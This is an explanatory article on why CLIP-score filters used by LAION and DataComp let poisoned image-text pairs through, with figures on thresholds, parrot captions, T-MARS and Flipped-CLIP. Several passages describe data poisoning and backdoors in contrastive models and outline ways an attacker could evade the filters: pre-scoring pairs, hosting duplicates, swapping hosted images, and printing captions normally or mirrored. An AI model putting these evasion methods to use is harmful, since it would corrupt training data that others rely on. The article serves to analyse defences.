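# Why CLIP-score filters fail to catch poisoned image–text pairs

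## How a CLIP score compares an image with a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the two vectors point in similar directions when the image and the text belong together. People who build training datasets use this to filter the billions of image–text pairs they collect from the web, because much of the text has little to do with its image. They compute how similar the two vectors are for each pair and drop every pair that falls below a chosen value. LAION and DataComp, two widely used public image–text datasets, were both filtered this way.

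Anyone can publish an image with a caption on the open web, so an attacker can publish pairs that will make a model misbehave once it is trained on them. The CLIP check that throws out other bad pairs also removes some of these. Which ones it lets through depends on what the check computes.

### Two encoders and one shared space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 query terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. The two networks are *encoders*, and the list of numbers that an encoder produces is an *embedding*, or vector. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length (512 numbers in the version named ViT-B/32), so one can compare any image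 with any text.

The team first trained a network to predict the exact words of a caption from the image. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, three times more slowly than a much simpler network that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing word prediction with the easier task of picking the right caption from a set of candidates made training about four times more efficient than it was with the simpler network.

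That easier task is contrastive training. The model encodes all the images and texts in a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N similarities. N of these are for real pairs, which occurred together on the web, and the other N² − N are for mismatched ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the real pairs and lower the others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Nobody had to label anything, because the wrong captions are the captions of the other images in the batch.

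For a single image, the quantity that training pushes down (the loss) is

loss = −log [ exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …) ]

Here s₀ is the image's similarity to its own caption, s₁, s₂ and so on are its similarities to the wrong captions, and τ is the *temperature*, a small number that magnifies the differences between similarities. The fraction is the right caption's share of the total. A second loss of the same form compares each text with all the images, and training minimises the average of the two losses. The temperature is also learned during training. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value in CLIP as 1/100, which means multiplying every similarity by 100 before taking the exponential.

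### The score, with numbers

"Similarity" in all of this means *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The *CLIP score* of an image–text pair is the cosine similarity of the image's embedding and the text's embedding. Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying two vectors entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

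Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. A photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding (1, 2, 2), with length 3. The caption "a dog on a beach" has (7, 4, −4), with length 9, and the caption "a bowl of soup" has (2, 1, −2), with length 3. The dot product of the photograph and the dog caption is 7 + 8 − 8 = 7, and dividing by the two lengths gives a score of 7 / (3 × 9), or about 0.26. For the soup caption the dot product is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the score is 0. A curator who discards pairs scoring below a *threshold* of 0.2 keeps the dog pair and drops the soup pair. The cosine between the two captions is 26/27, or about 0.96, so they are much closer to each other than either is to the photograph. The toy numbers exaggerate this pattern, but real CLIP embeddings show it too.

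Published scores often come on another scale. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the score as a way to grade machine-written captions without human reference captions, and defined

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos, 0)

They chose 2.5 because the raw cosines they saw ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, and the factor stretches that range to about 0 to 1. They warned that the factor suits only ViT-B/32. Others, such as *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024), multiply by 100. The dog pair therefore has a raw score of 0.26, a CLIPScore of 0.65, and a score of 26 when multiplied by 100. Scaling does not change which of two positive scores is higher, so it makes no difference to a filter, but it matters when comparing thresholds from different papers.

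### Why a good match scores about 0.3

A correct caption usually scores well below 1. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) report an average score of 0.26 between an image and its own caption in *I Can't Believe There's No Images!*. *Modest-Align* (2025), which multiplies scores by 100, reports scores around 30 for four captioned-image datasets, with COCO highest at 30.48. The two COCO figures probably differ because Gu and colleagues used a different encoder, the larger ViT-L/14, which suggests that a CLIP score depends on the encoder as well as the pair. Class names alone score no higher than full captions. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024), the scores of small photographs with their correct class names peak around 0.25.

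Mismatched pairs score near zero on average. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average score around zero between COCO images and COCO captions, apparently over all combinations, nearly all of which are mismatches. *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise found, in a test on 5,000 pairs, that the original CLIP's score can come close to zero for unpaired images and texts. A wrong caption that shares an object with the image will score higher than these averages. The typical scores of wrong and good captions are thus about 0.3 apart, and every threshold has to fall between them.

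The main reason is the loss, which rewards an encoder for placing the right caption closer to the image than the wrong ones. The absolute distance hardly matters. Suppose the right caption has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the image and all 32,767 wrong captions have 0.1. With a temperature of 1/100, the right caption already takes 99.6 per cent of the total in the formula above, so training would gain almost nothing by pulling the pair closer. Real batches are harder because some wrong captions nearly fit, but the same reasoning applies.

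Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the shared space, a separation they called the *modality gap*. Across 5,000 COCO pairs, the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Gu and colleagues found that, as a result, two unrelated COCO captions have an average cosine of 0.35, higher than the 0.26 between an image and the caption that describes it.

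Liang and colleagues trace the gap between image and text embeddings to two causes. An encoder with random starting weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders start with different cones. The contrastive loss at low temperature then keeps the cones apart. The loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose when the team shifted the embeddings to close the gap. At higher temperatures, closing the gap no longer raised the loss. They also trained two small models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one and from almost nothing (0.04) to 0.75 in the other.

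Later work disputes this diagnosis. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because a gap remained in an idealised set-up without the other suspected causes. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) attributes it to an imbalance of information between images and captions. A data curator does not need to settle the cause, because matched pairs still rank above mismatched ones, as *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also notes. But a curator cannot read a score of 0.3 as "a 30 per cent match". Gu and colleagues raised the average score of matching pairs from 0.26 to 0.62 by moving every caption vector by the same fixed amount. A captioning model trained on the moved vectors did about as well as before, scoring 92.8 on CIDEr, a common caption metric, compared with 94.4.

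### What curators get out of it

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that LAION and DataComp share. A crawler collects images together with their alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for when an image cannot load. A pretrained CLIP model then scores each pair, and the curators discard the pairs below a threshold. This check is needed because some alt-text does not describe its image. In a survey of the million most popular websites that the paper cites, 10.9 per cent of the home-page images with alt-text had only uninformative words like "blank".

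The CLIP score is attractive mostly for practical reasons. People can't check billions of pairs by hand, and the score needs neither labels nor reference captions. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, a billion pairs would take about 174 days, or a few hours on a thousand cards.

The score also works well on plain descriptions. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of human-written captions, one right for the image and one wrong, and it ranked the right one higher 99.3 per cent of the time. When the wrong caption differed from the right one by a single noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the figure fell to 87.2 per cent. The score did much worse on captions that do more than describe. For news photographs, it agreed with human judges on the better of two captions only 65 per cent of the time, where guessing gives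 50. It usually failed on captions that nobody could verify from the picture alone. Given a literal caption and a livelier one that comments on the image, it favoured the literal one 80 per cent of the time, although people found the livelier one more engaging in 65 per cent of cases. The score is therefore largely a check that the things the text names are in the picture. *Two Effects, One Trigger* confirmed that models of this kind have a bias towards objects. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) states a related limit, which is that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered collection of words when comparing it with an image.

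### Poisoned pairs, and how to count them

*Data poisoning* is the insertion of malicious examples into a training set so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned web images and showed that very few poisoned pairs are enough. With three poisoned pairs, the model put one chosen image into a class of the attacker's choosing with 40 per cent probability. With 300, they could install a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model misclassify any image carrying a small patch, which worked about half the time. The share of test inputs on which the trained model shows the attacker's intended behaviour is usually called the *attack success rate*.

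An attacker can poison a dataset by pairing pictures of one thing with captions about another. A malicious pair like this, whose text visibly does not match its image, is a *dirty-label* poison. In a *clean-label* poison, the text fits what a person sees in the image, and the harm comes in some other way. A CLIP check is built to find mismatches, so it should have a fair chance of catching dirty-label pairs but is probably less likely to catch clean-label ones. Carlini and Terzis write that the automated cleaning of large web datasets, such as the removal of duplicate images, is "not intended to be a security mechanism".

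Poison can also enter at a later stage. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. Developers usually finish training it with *visual instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on images paired with questions, answers and dialogues. The text in these pairs is often a long machine-written conversation, but the original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

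Two rates describe how well a filter works against poison. *Poison recall* is the share of poisoned examples that it removes, and the *clean false-positive rate* is the share of clean examples that it removes by mistake. A filter detects poison only to the extent that its recall exceeds its clean false-positive rate. If a filter drops the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of 3 million pairs and catches 210 of the 300 poisoned ones, its recall is 70 per cent, but dropping the same number of pairs at random would catch about as many. Even a very high recall may not be enough. At 99 per cent, three of the 300 poisoned pairs survive, and Carlini and Terzis got their 40 per cent with three.

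### Plausible text and harmful training

A CLIP score estimates whether a text is plausible for an image, according to one encoder. It does not measure what a model will learn from training on the pair. The formula uses only an image vector and a text vector, so it leaves out the model being trained and the other pairs in the dataset, both of which affect what the model learns. The curator computes the score with one encoder, the *check encoder*. The model being trained often has a different one, the *victim encoder*, which may embed the same image quite differently.

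A high CLIP score does not guarantee that a pair is good training data, even when nobody is attacking. Hong and colleagues point to earlier work in which using a better CLIP model as the filter did not always lead to better downstream models, and they complain that nobody has properly defined the "alignment" that the filter is supposed to secure. A photograph of a pill bottle, paired with a fluent sentence recommending the pills for a disease they do not treat, may well score high because the pills are in the picture. OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so anyone, including an attacker, can compute a pair's score before putting it on the web.

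## LAION: a fixed threshold, and captions printed inside the image

Until the summer of 2021, the largest public image–text datasets held around 10 million pairs. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million pairs and kept them private. LAION, a volunteer group that builds open datasets, released LAION-400M, with 413 million pairs, in August 2021 and LAION-5B in March 2022. LAION filtered both by CLIP score.

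### From a web page to a training pair

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe the pipeline in *LAION-400M*, and Schuhmann (2021) adds details in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, the announcement he wrote for the group. The raw material came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the web, and the pages dated from 2014 to 2021. The team worked from Common Crawl's metadata files, which list the links and image tags on each page and are much quicker to process than the pages themselves. They took every image tag that had alt-text, downloaded the image, and put each pair through these steps:

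1. Drop the pair if the alt-text has fewer than five characters.
2. Drop it if the image file is smaller than 5 KB.
3. Drop it if the same combination of web address and alt-text is already in the dataset.
4. Compute the CLIP score with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and drop the pair if the score is below 0.3.
5. Use the CLIP embedding of the image to tag sexual content, and drop pairs that might be illegal.

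An attacker can easily write a web page that satisfies the length and size rules. The duplicate rule is also loose. Schuhmann points out that the same image and caption can enter twice from two addresses, and that the same image with a different caption does not count as a duplicate. An attacker who wanted 300 copies of a poisoned pair could host them at 300 addresses. The CLIP-score filter is the only step that compares the image with its caption.

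LAION distributes a list of web addresses with the alt-text and CLIP score of each pair, and users download the images themselves. The published score was computed from the image that LAION downloaded in 2021. Whoever controls the address can later put a different image there, and the list entry and its score stay the same. Images also change or vanish by accident. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who propose a repair to the filter in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that in 3.7 per cent the caption had nothing to do with the image, typically because the image link was missing.

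### How LAION chose 0.3

The LAION-400M paper says only that the team selected the threshold "based on human inspections". According to Schuhmann's announcement, the team tried several values and judged how well the texts fitted the images. Values such as 0.28 and 0.29 also seemed acceptable in many cases, but after more inspection they chose 0.3 to be conservative. Neither account gives the number of pairs they inspected or the standard for a good fit.

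Schuhmann's team checked the finished dataset by annotating 3,456 pairs and found three bad captions, or 0.09 per cent. This is decent evidence that the threshold removes visible mismatches, although the later sample by Maini and colleagues had a much higher rate. The check covered only pairs that had already passed, so it can't show how many good pairs the threshold removed. The annotators would also have counted a clean-label poison as a good caption.

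Some later papers give a different threshold. Maini and colleagues write that LAION-400M dropped pairs below 0.281. The LAION paper and the announcement both give 0.3, as do Hong and colleagues, so 0.3 is almost certainly right. The 0.281 figure may have come from DataComp, since Hong and colleagues report it as the ViT-B/32 score that separates the top 30 per cent of DataComp's raw pairs from the rest. Anyone who rebuilds the LAION-400M filter with 0.281 will keep pairs scoring between 0.281 and 0.3, which LAION dropped.

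### LAION-5B and its lower thresholds

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) applied nearly the same recipe to about 50 billion candidate images in *LAION-5B*. They kept ViT-B/32 as the check encoder for consistency, because OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when the work began. They dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all other pairs scoring below 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP for the other languages. This removed around 90 per cent of the candidates.

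The remaining 5.85 billion pairs make up a dataset 14 times the size of LAION-400M, according to the announcement, also titled *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022). Of these pairs, 2.32 billion have English text and are called LAION-2B-en. Another 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages. The software could not detect a language for the last 1.27 billion, often because the text was just the name of a product or place.

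LAION-2B-en therefore admits pairs that would have failed the 2021 filter. According to Knowing Machines' *models all the way*, a secondary account of how LAION built the dataset, the developers chose 0.26 to 0.28 by training a model on samples from Common Crawl and testing it on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet. If that is right, they had stopped basing the threshold on human judgement of matches and started basing it on a trained model's accuracy. *DataComp* (2023) tested a range of thresholds and found that this accuracy does vary with the threshold. Neither method tests the threshold against malicious pairs.

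LAION's filter dropped about nine in ten candidate pairs, and an attacker whose pairs scored like ordinary web pairs would have lost the same share. But LAION published its thresholds and its choice of encoder, so an attacker could score pairs in advance and post only those above 0.28.

Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. The filter for illegal content also relied on CLIP embeddings, and it too had gaps. Hong and colleagues recount that a researcher later identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led to its removal from the web in December 2023.

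*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the LAION family the most common of the open datasets used to replicate CLIP. Anyone who trains on these lists relies on thresholds set in 2021 and 2022. The textbook's list of typical cleaning steps gives no threshold value, so it is not evidence that people building new datasets in 2025 and 2026 still fix a score in advance. In 2023, DataComp had already tried keeping a fixed share of the pairs instead.

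### Parrot captions

The best-documented failure of the LAION filter occurs without an attacker, when an image contains its own caption. CLIP can match a printed word to the same word in a caption, so such an image tends to score high whatever else it shows. Book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides are common examples.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions in LAION-2B-en repeat words printed in the image. A *parrot caption* repeats at least one such word. The team ran text-recognition software over nearly 2 billion images and compared the words it found with the captions. The software found text in 54.6 per cent of the images, and about a third of all images had a parrot caption. Across the dataset, 15 per cent of the words in captions also appeared in the image, or 30 per cent when the team counted near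 matches to allow for the software's spelling mistakes.

They also looked at CC12M, an older dataset whose makers cleaned it with hand-written rules instead of CLIP. In CC12M, 37 per cent of the images contained writing and 6 per cent of caption words appeared in the image. This fits the idea that filtering by CLIP score concentrates pairs whose captions repeat text in the image, but the two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

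In a more direct test, the team removed the writing from the images and scored the pairs again with ViT-B/32, the check encoder LAION had used. They removed it by *inpainting*, which fills in a region of an image from the pixels around it, and left the captions unchanged. In one version they painted out all the writing, and in another only the words that also occur in the caption. Painting over any part of a picture could lower its score, so for each version they made a control by painting out areas where writing appeared in other images.

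| Image | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Contains no writing | 0.322 |
| Contains writing, unchanged | 0.336 |
| All writing painted out | 0.297 |
| Control for painting out all writing | 0.326 |
| Words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Control for painting out shared words | 0.334 |

Painting out the shared words lowered the average score by about 0.037, while the control lowered it by only 0.002, so almost all of the drop comes from losing the words themselves. Even before any words are painted out, images with writing score higher than images without it.

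With its writing removed, the average image scores 0.297 and would still pass LAION's threshold of 0.28, so the averages don't show that every image with writing got in because of its writing. But the drop of about 0.04 from 0.336 removes most of the margin above the threshold, so many individual pairs probably fall below it. Some pairs, such as a bag with the name "EMILY" on it, scored higher after the removal because the writing had been a distraction.

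In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues printed common words from LAION captions on plain backgrounds and scored each image against its word. The average was 0.317 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which is above the thresholds of both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en and nearly as high as the 0.322 for the LAION images without writing. With a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B-en, the average rose to 0.368. Training on the filtered data seems to have strengthened the bias, which matters because curators can use the new model as a check encoder.

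### High scores and poor training data

Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B-en to test whether pairs with printed captions are useful. A model trained on 12 million random pairs reached 31.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 37.0 per cent when none of the 12 million images contained writing, and 12.9 per cent when all of them did.

They also sorted pairs by how much the CLIP score changed after they painted out the writing in the image. A model trained on 3 million pairs whose score rose reached 12.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. A model trained on 3 million pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 reached only 0.6 per cent, even though those pairs had a higher average original score (0.376 against 0.319).

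Printed text is most dominant in the top 5 per cent of LAION-2B-en by CLIP score, so raising the threshold may not help. Maini and colleagues tried a stricter cut, keeping only the higher-scoring half of 64 million LAION pairs. With the same amount of computation, one of their models reached 26.3 per cent on ImageNet when trained on all the pairs and 25.7 per cent when trained on the higher-scoring half.

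Images with printed captions can help a model learn to read. When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another kind of vision-language model, on images containing text, it answered 19.1 per cent of questions correctly on a benchmark that requires reading text in pictures, compared with 15.4 per cent after training on random pairs. On a benchmark of general questions about pictures, it scored 68.9 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent after training on random pairs. A curator who wants a model that can read therefore cannot simply delete every image that contains text.

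These results also suggest that someone could easily get a mismatched pair past the filter by printing its caption, or a few words of it, on the image. The writing could be small, since Lin and colleagues found that bigger writing did not usually score higher and that small writing could dominate the score. They did not test whether such a dirty-label pair would also make an effective poison. Part of the model's training signal would go into reading the words instead of linking the caption to the object shown.

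### T-MARS: cover the writing and score again

The simplest fix is to remove every image that contains text. Lin and colleagues did this to LAION-2B-en, required a CLIP score above 0.3, added a filter for visual quality, and removed near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on them gave words printed on plain backgrounds an average score of 0.163, about half the score from OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP, though the comparison is not quite fair because OpenAI's model had about four times as much training data.

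Maini and colleagues argue from the 500 pairs they sorted by hand that removing all such images wastes good data. In 103 of these pairs, the writing was the only thing that matched the caption. In another 96, the rest of the picture matched it too, as with a wine bottle that has "vintage" on its label and the caption "vintage wine". A filter that drops every image with printed text would remove these 96 as well.

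To test the value of each type, they started with 180,000 captioned images, added more pairs of one type at a time, and measured the resulting model's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes. Images with useful visual content helped by about the same amount whether or not they had writing on them. Images where only the writing matched the caption did as much harm as images with a wrong caption.

T-MARS, which stands for Text-Masking and Re-Scoring, works as follows:

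1. A text detector finds the areas of the image that contain writing. It does not read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than text recognition.
2. The program fills each area with the average colour of the pixels around it.
3. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption.
4. The curator drops the pairs with the lowest masked scores and trains on the original, unmasked images of those that remain.

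In the sample of 500, dropping the half with the lowest masked scores removed 95 of the 103 images where only the writing matched the caption. On 64 million LAION pairs, T-MARS raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 per cent for one type of model and from 20.4 to 25.8 per cent for another. On DataComp's benchmark with 128 million raw pairs, T-MARS alone reached 33.0 per cent, 5.7 percentage points more than filtering by plain CLIP score, which reached 27.3. The 6.5-point gain that Maini and colleagues highlight comes from combining T-MARS with a second filter, which reached 33.8 per cent.

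The method still discards a lot of good data. In the sample, it removed 76 of the 234 images that had no writing and whose picture matched the caption, because their scores were low to begin with. It also removed 50 of the 96 images where both the picture and the writing matched. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the CLIP score is noisy and not well calibrated from one image to the next, and masking does not change that.

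Masking should work on an attacker's mismatched pair that passes the filter only because of a printed caption, provided the detector finds the writing. It doesn't help if the picture matches its text, or if the attacker has changed the pixels in a less visible way, because there is no writing to mask. Maini and colleagues measured accuracy on clean benchmarks and did not test the method on poisoned data.

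In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to captions. They noticed that numbers can distort the score. For a picture of a phone, CLIP gave its highest score to a caption with the wrong model number and its lowest to a correct caption without a number. They therefore deleted numbers and bracketed text from the captions before scoring them with a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The gains were small and inconsistent. On DataComp's smallest benchmark, ImageNet accuracy fell from 5.1 to 4.8 per cent when they kept the top 30 per cent of pairs, and rose from 4.4 to 4.6 per cent when they kept the top 40 per cent.

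### Flipped-CLIP: mirror the image

*The Devil is in the Details* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a paper from ByteDance, describes a simpler way to stop CLIP from matching printed words, which needs no text detector. The curator mirrors the image left to right and then computes the ordinary CLIP score. Developers of image models often add mirrored copies of images to the training data, but OpenAI did not do this for CLIP. CLIP is therefore poor at recognising mirrored writing, while objects such as dogs look much the same when mirrored.

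Mirroring an image can lower its CLIP score sharply. Yu and colleagues show six examples that score between 0.40 and 0.48 originally and between 0.08 and 0.17 when mirrored. One, a deck plan of a cruise ship, falls from 0.401 to 0.079. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the typical drop is surely smaller. The scores come from the larger ViT-L/14 model, so they are not directly comparable with LAION's thresholds. Yu and colleagues set their threshold for mirrored images at 0.19.

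Mirroring's separate contribution to accuracy is harder to determine than that of T-MARS. The team trained models on the top 10 per cent of pairs, the top 20 per cent and so on, ranked by either the ordinary or the flipped score. They report that the flipped score did clearly better when they kept 40 per cent or less, especially at 10 and 20 per cent, but show this only in a chart with a single training run per point. Their complete pipeline averaged 36.2 per cent over 38 tasks, compared with 32.8 for DataComp's best baseline. It also removes duplicates, adds a second matching model and selects images that resemble the test tasks, so one can't credit the whole gain to mirroring.

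Some bad pairs still pass the flipped-score filter. The second matching model, BLIP, rejected pairs with captions such as "Steam user avatar image" and "NAMESET", which had flipped scores of about 0.27 to 0.28. The flipped score also penalises images containing text that would be useful to learn from. Yu and colleagues found that their filtered data gave an average accuracy of only 12.2 per cent on two digit-reading benchmarks. Adding back 1.6 million images containing digits from the raw data raised that average to 30.4 per cent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 32.9 to 31.8 per cent.

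Yu and colleagues also tried filtering with a stronger encoder, but the model trained on the resulting data was less accurate. It scored 29.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 31.7 per cent for a model trained on the same amount of data selected with OpenAI's ViT-L/14. They could not explain the difference. They also found that filtering methods they had developed on 128 million pairs gave inconsistent results on a larger pool.

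Mirroring was meant for carelessly made web data, and an attacker could easily defeat it. An attacker who knew that a curator scored only the mirrored image could print the caption backwards, so that flipping the image would make the text readable before CLIP scored it. If the curator required a pair to pass with both the original and the mirrored image, the attacker could print the caption twice, once in each direction.

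## DataComp: what each threshold keeps and what it discards

LAION's developers chose their thresholds before anyone had compared many thresholds under equal conditions. *DataComp* made that comparison in 2023, using the same pool of web pairs, training code and tests in every run and changing only which pairs the model trained on. Any difference between two models of the same size therefore comes from the data or from chance.

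### One pool, one recipe, 38 tests

DataComp's pool, CommonPool, holds 12.8 billion pairs of images and alt-text. DataComp found about 88 billion candidates in Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022, tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. It dropped about 19 per cent of these as sexual or otherwise unsafe, removed images that nearly duplicated a test image, and drew the final pool at random from the rest. It did not filter by CLIP score, so the pool resembles what a curator has before applying a threshold.

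Like LAION, DataComp distributes web addresses. To guard against poisoning by swapped images, it also publishes a hash of each image, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file changes. The hash does not protect against a pair that was malicious from the start.

DataComp's standard code trains a CLIP model from scratch on the subset a filter selects, then runs 38 *zero-shot* tests on it, meaning that the model gets no training on the tasks themselves. Most of the tests involve image classification, and some involve matching images to captions. To classify an image, the code turns each class name into a short caption and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's.

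DataComp also fixes the amount of training. At the largest scale, every model trains on 12.8 billion examples, whatever the size of its dataset. If a filter keeps 6.4 billion pairs, the model trains on each pair twice; if it keeps 3.2 billion, four times. A stricter filter therefore saves no computation, and the model trains on fewer distinct pairs, more times each. The smaller scales use random subsets of the pool, with 12.8 million, 128 million and 1.28 billion pairs. A training run takes about four GPU-hours at the smallest scale and about 40,000 at the largest.

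### The same cut-off under two encoders

DataComp mostly fixed the share of pairs to keep and set the CLIP-score threshold to match, whereas LAION fixed the threshold and kept however many pairs passed. DataComp set thresholds this way for two CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14.

| Share of the pool kept | Cut-off with ViT-B/32 | Cut-off with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |
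| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 40% | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

The share of pairs a threshold keeps depends on the encoder. LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3 keeps 20 per cent of this pool with ViT-B/32 and slightly less than 10 per cent with ViT-L/14. A pair that scored 0.25 with both encoders would be in the top 30 per cent with ViT-L/14 but only just in the top 50 per cent with ViT-B/32.

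The scores are also packed closely together. With ViT-B/32, four fifths of the pool lies between 0.193 and 0.325, so a small change in score moves a pair past many others. In the test by Lin and colleagues, shared printed words raised the score by 0.037 on average. That increase would move a pair scoring 0.263 from the edge of the top 40 per cent to the edge of the top 20 per cent.

If a crawler adds a few billion junk pairs to the pool, a fixed cut-off of 0.281 still rejects most of them. A filter that keeps the top 30 per cent has to lower its cut-off to fill the larger quota, so some pairs that failed before will now pass.

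### Accuracy against the share kept

*DataComp* reports these results at its smallest scale, with ViT-B/32 as the filtering encoder. The last column gives results for random subsets of the same size, where available.

| Share kept | Pairs left | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy with a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 129,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Top 3% | 384,000 | 0.6% | – |
| Top 10% | 1.3 million | 2.6% | 1.0% |
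| Top 20% | 2.6 million | 5.1% | – |
| Top 30% | 3.8 million | 4.5% | – |
| Top 40% | 5.1 million | 5.2% | – |
| Top 50% | 6.4 million | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Top 75% | 9.6 million | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Top 90% | 11.5 million | 2.8% | – |
| Everything | 12.8 million | 2.5% | 2.5% |

These accuracies are very low because the training run is tiny, though guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give only 0.1 per cent. The differences between the rows from 20 to 50 per cent follow no pattern and are probably noise. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings (2026)*, which uses the same small benchmark, trains three models for each setting and reports how much they vary. The average over all 38 tests is smoother than the ImageNet column and peaks at 16.7 per cent when the filter keeps 30 or 40 per cent of the pool, compared with 13.3 per cent for the whole pool.

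The loosest thresholds in the table do badly because most of the raw pool is poor training data. DataComp gives the example of a picture of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". Contrastive training pulls the picture towards the file name, and the model learns nothing about bicycles from it. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of the pool keeps nearly all such pairs, and they take the place of useful pairs in the training run.

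At the strict end, the remaining pairs match well but there are too few of them. A model trained on the top 1 per cent sees the same 129,000 pairs about 100 times each and does hardly better than one trained on 129,000 random pairs. At the 128-million scale, discarding half the pool at random lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 17.6 to 17.1 per cent, but discarding 90 per cent lowered it to 10.7. A filter can thus discard a good deal with little loss of accuracy, but past some point the variety lost with each further cut outweighs the gain in quality.

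Text inside images could be another reason, since Lin and colleagues found that images with printed captions are concentrated at the very top of the score range. DataComp tested this indirectly by keeping the top 30 per cent of pairs but removing the highest-scoring 1, 2 or 5 per cent. At the smallest scale, ImageNet accuracy rose from 4.5 to between 5.2 and 5.6 per cent. At the next scale it changed by at most half a point, and the average over the 38 tests moved by less than a point at both scales. The highest-scoring pairs are therefore not very valuable, but removing them doesn't help much either, so the main problem with strict thresholds is probably that they keep too few pairs.

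The best share of pairs to keep depends on the data and the training run. In *Mind the Tail (2026)*, every model trained on pairs selected by CLIP score did worse on ImageNet than a model trained on the full set, which reached 32.4 per cent. Keeping 70 per cent of the pairs gave 28.6 per cent accuracy, and keeping 30 per cent gave 15.2. Selection by score beat random selection at most sizes, but was slightly worse when only 10 per cent of the pairs remained, at 3.2 against 3.6 per cent. Filtering can raise accuracy only if the pairs it removes were doing more harm than good, so a cleaner starting set would produce this pattern, as would a training run that gets shorter as the dataset shrinks.

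### Larger pools, and selecting by picture

In *DataComp*, the top 30 per cent has the advantage in ImageNet accuracy at every scale. The CLIP scores in this table come from ViT-L/14, except in the LAION-style filter, which uses ViT-B/32 with a cut-off of 0.28 and keeps only English captions.

| Pool size | No filter | LAION-style filter | Top 30% by score | Top 30% by score, and picture resembles ImageNet |
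|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 128 million | 17.6% | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 55.3% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 75.5% | 76.4% | 79.2% |

At 128 million pairs, accuracy is again highest when the filter keeps the top 30 per cent, at 27.3 per cent. It is 19.8 per cent for the top tenth, 25.4 for the top half and 18.8 for the top 90 per cent. The gain from filtering shrinks to about four points at the largest scale, where even the unfiltered pool contains plenty of good pairs.

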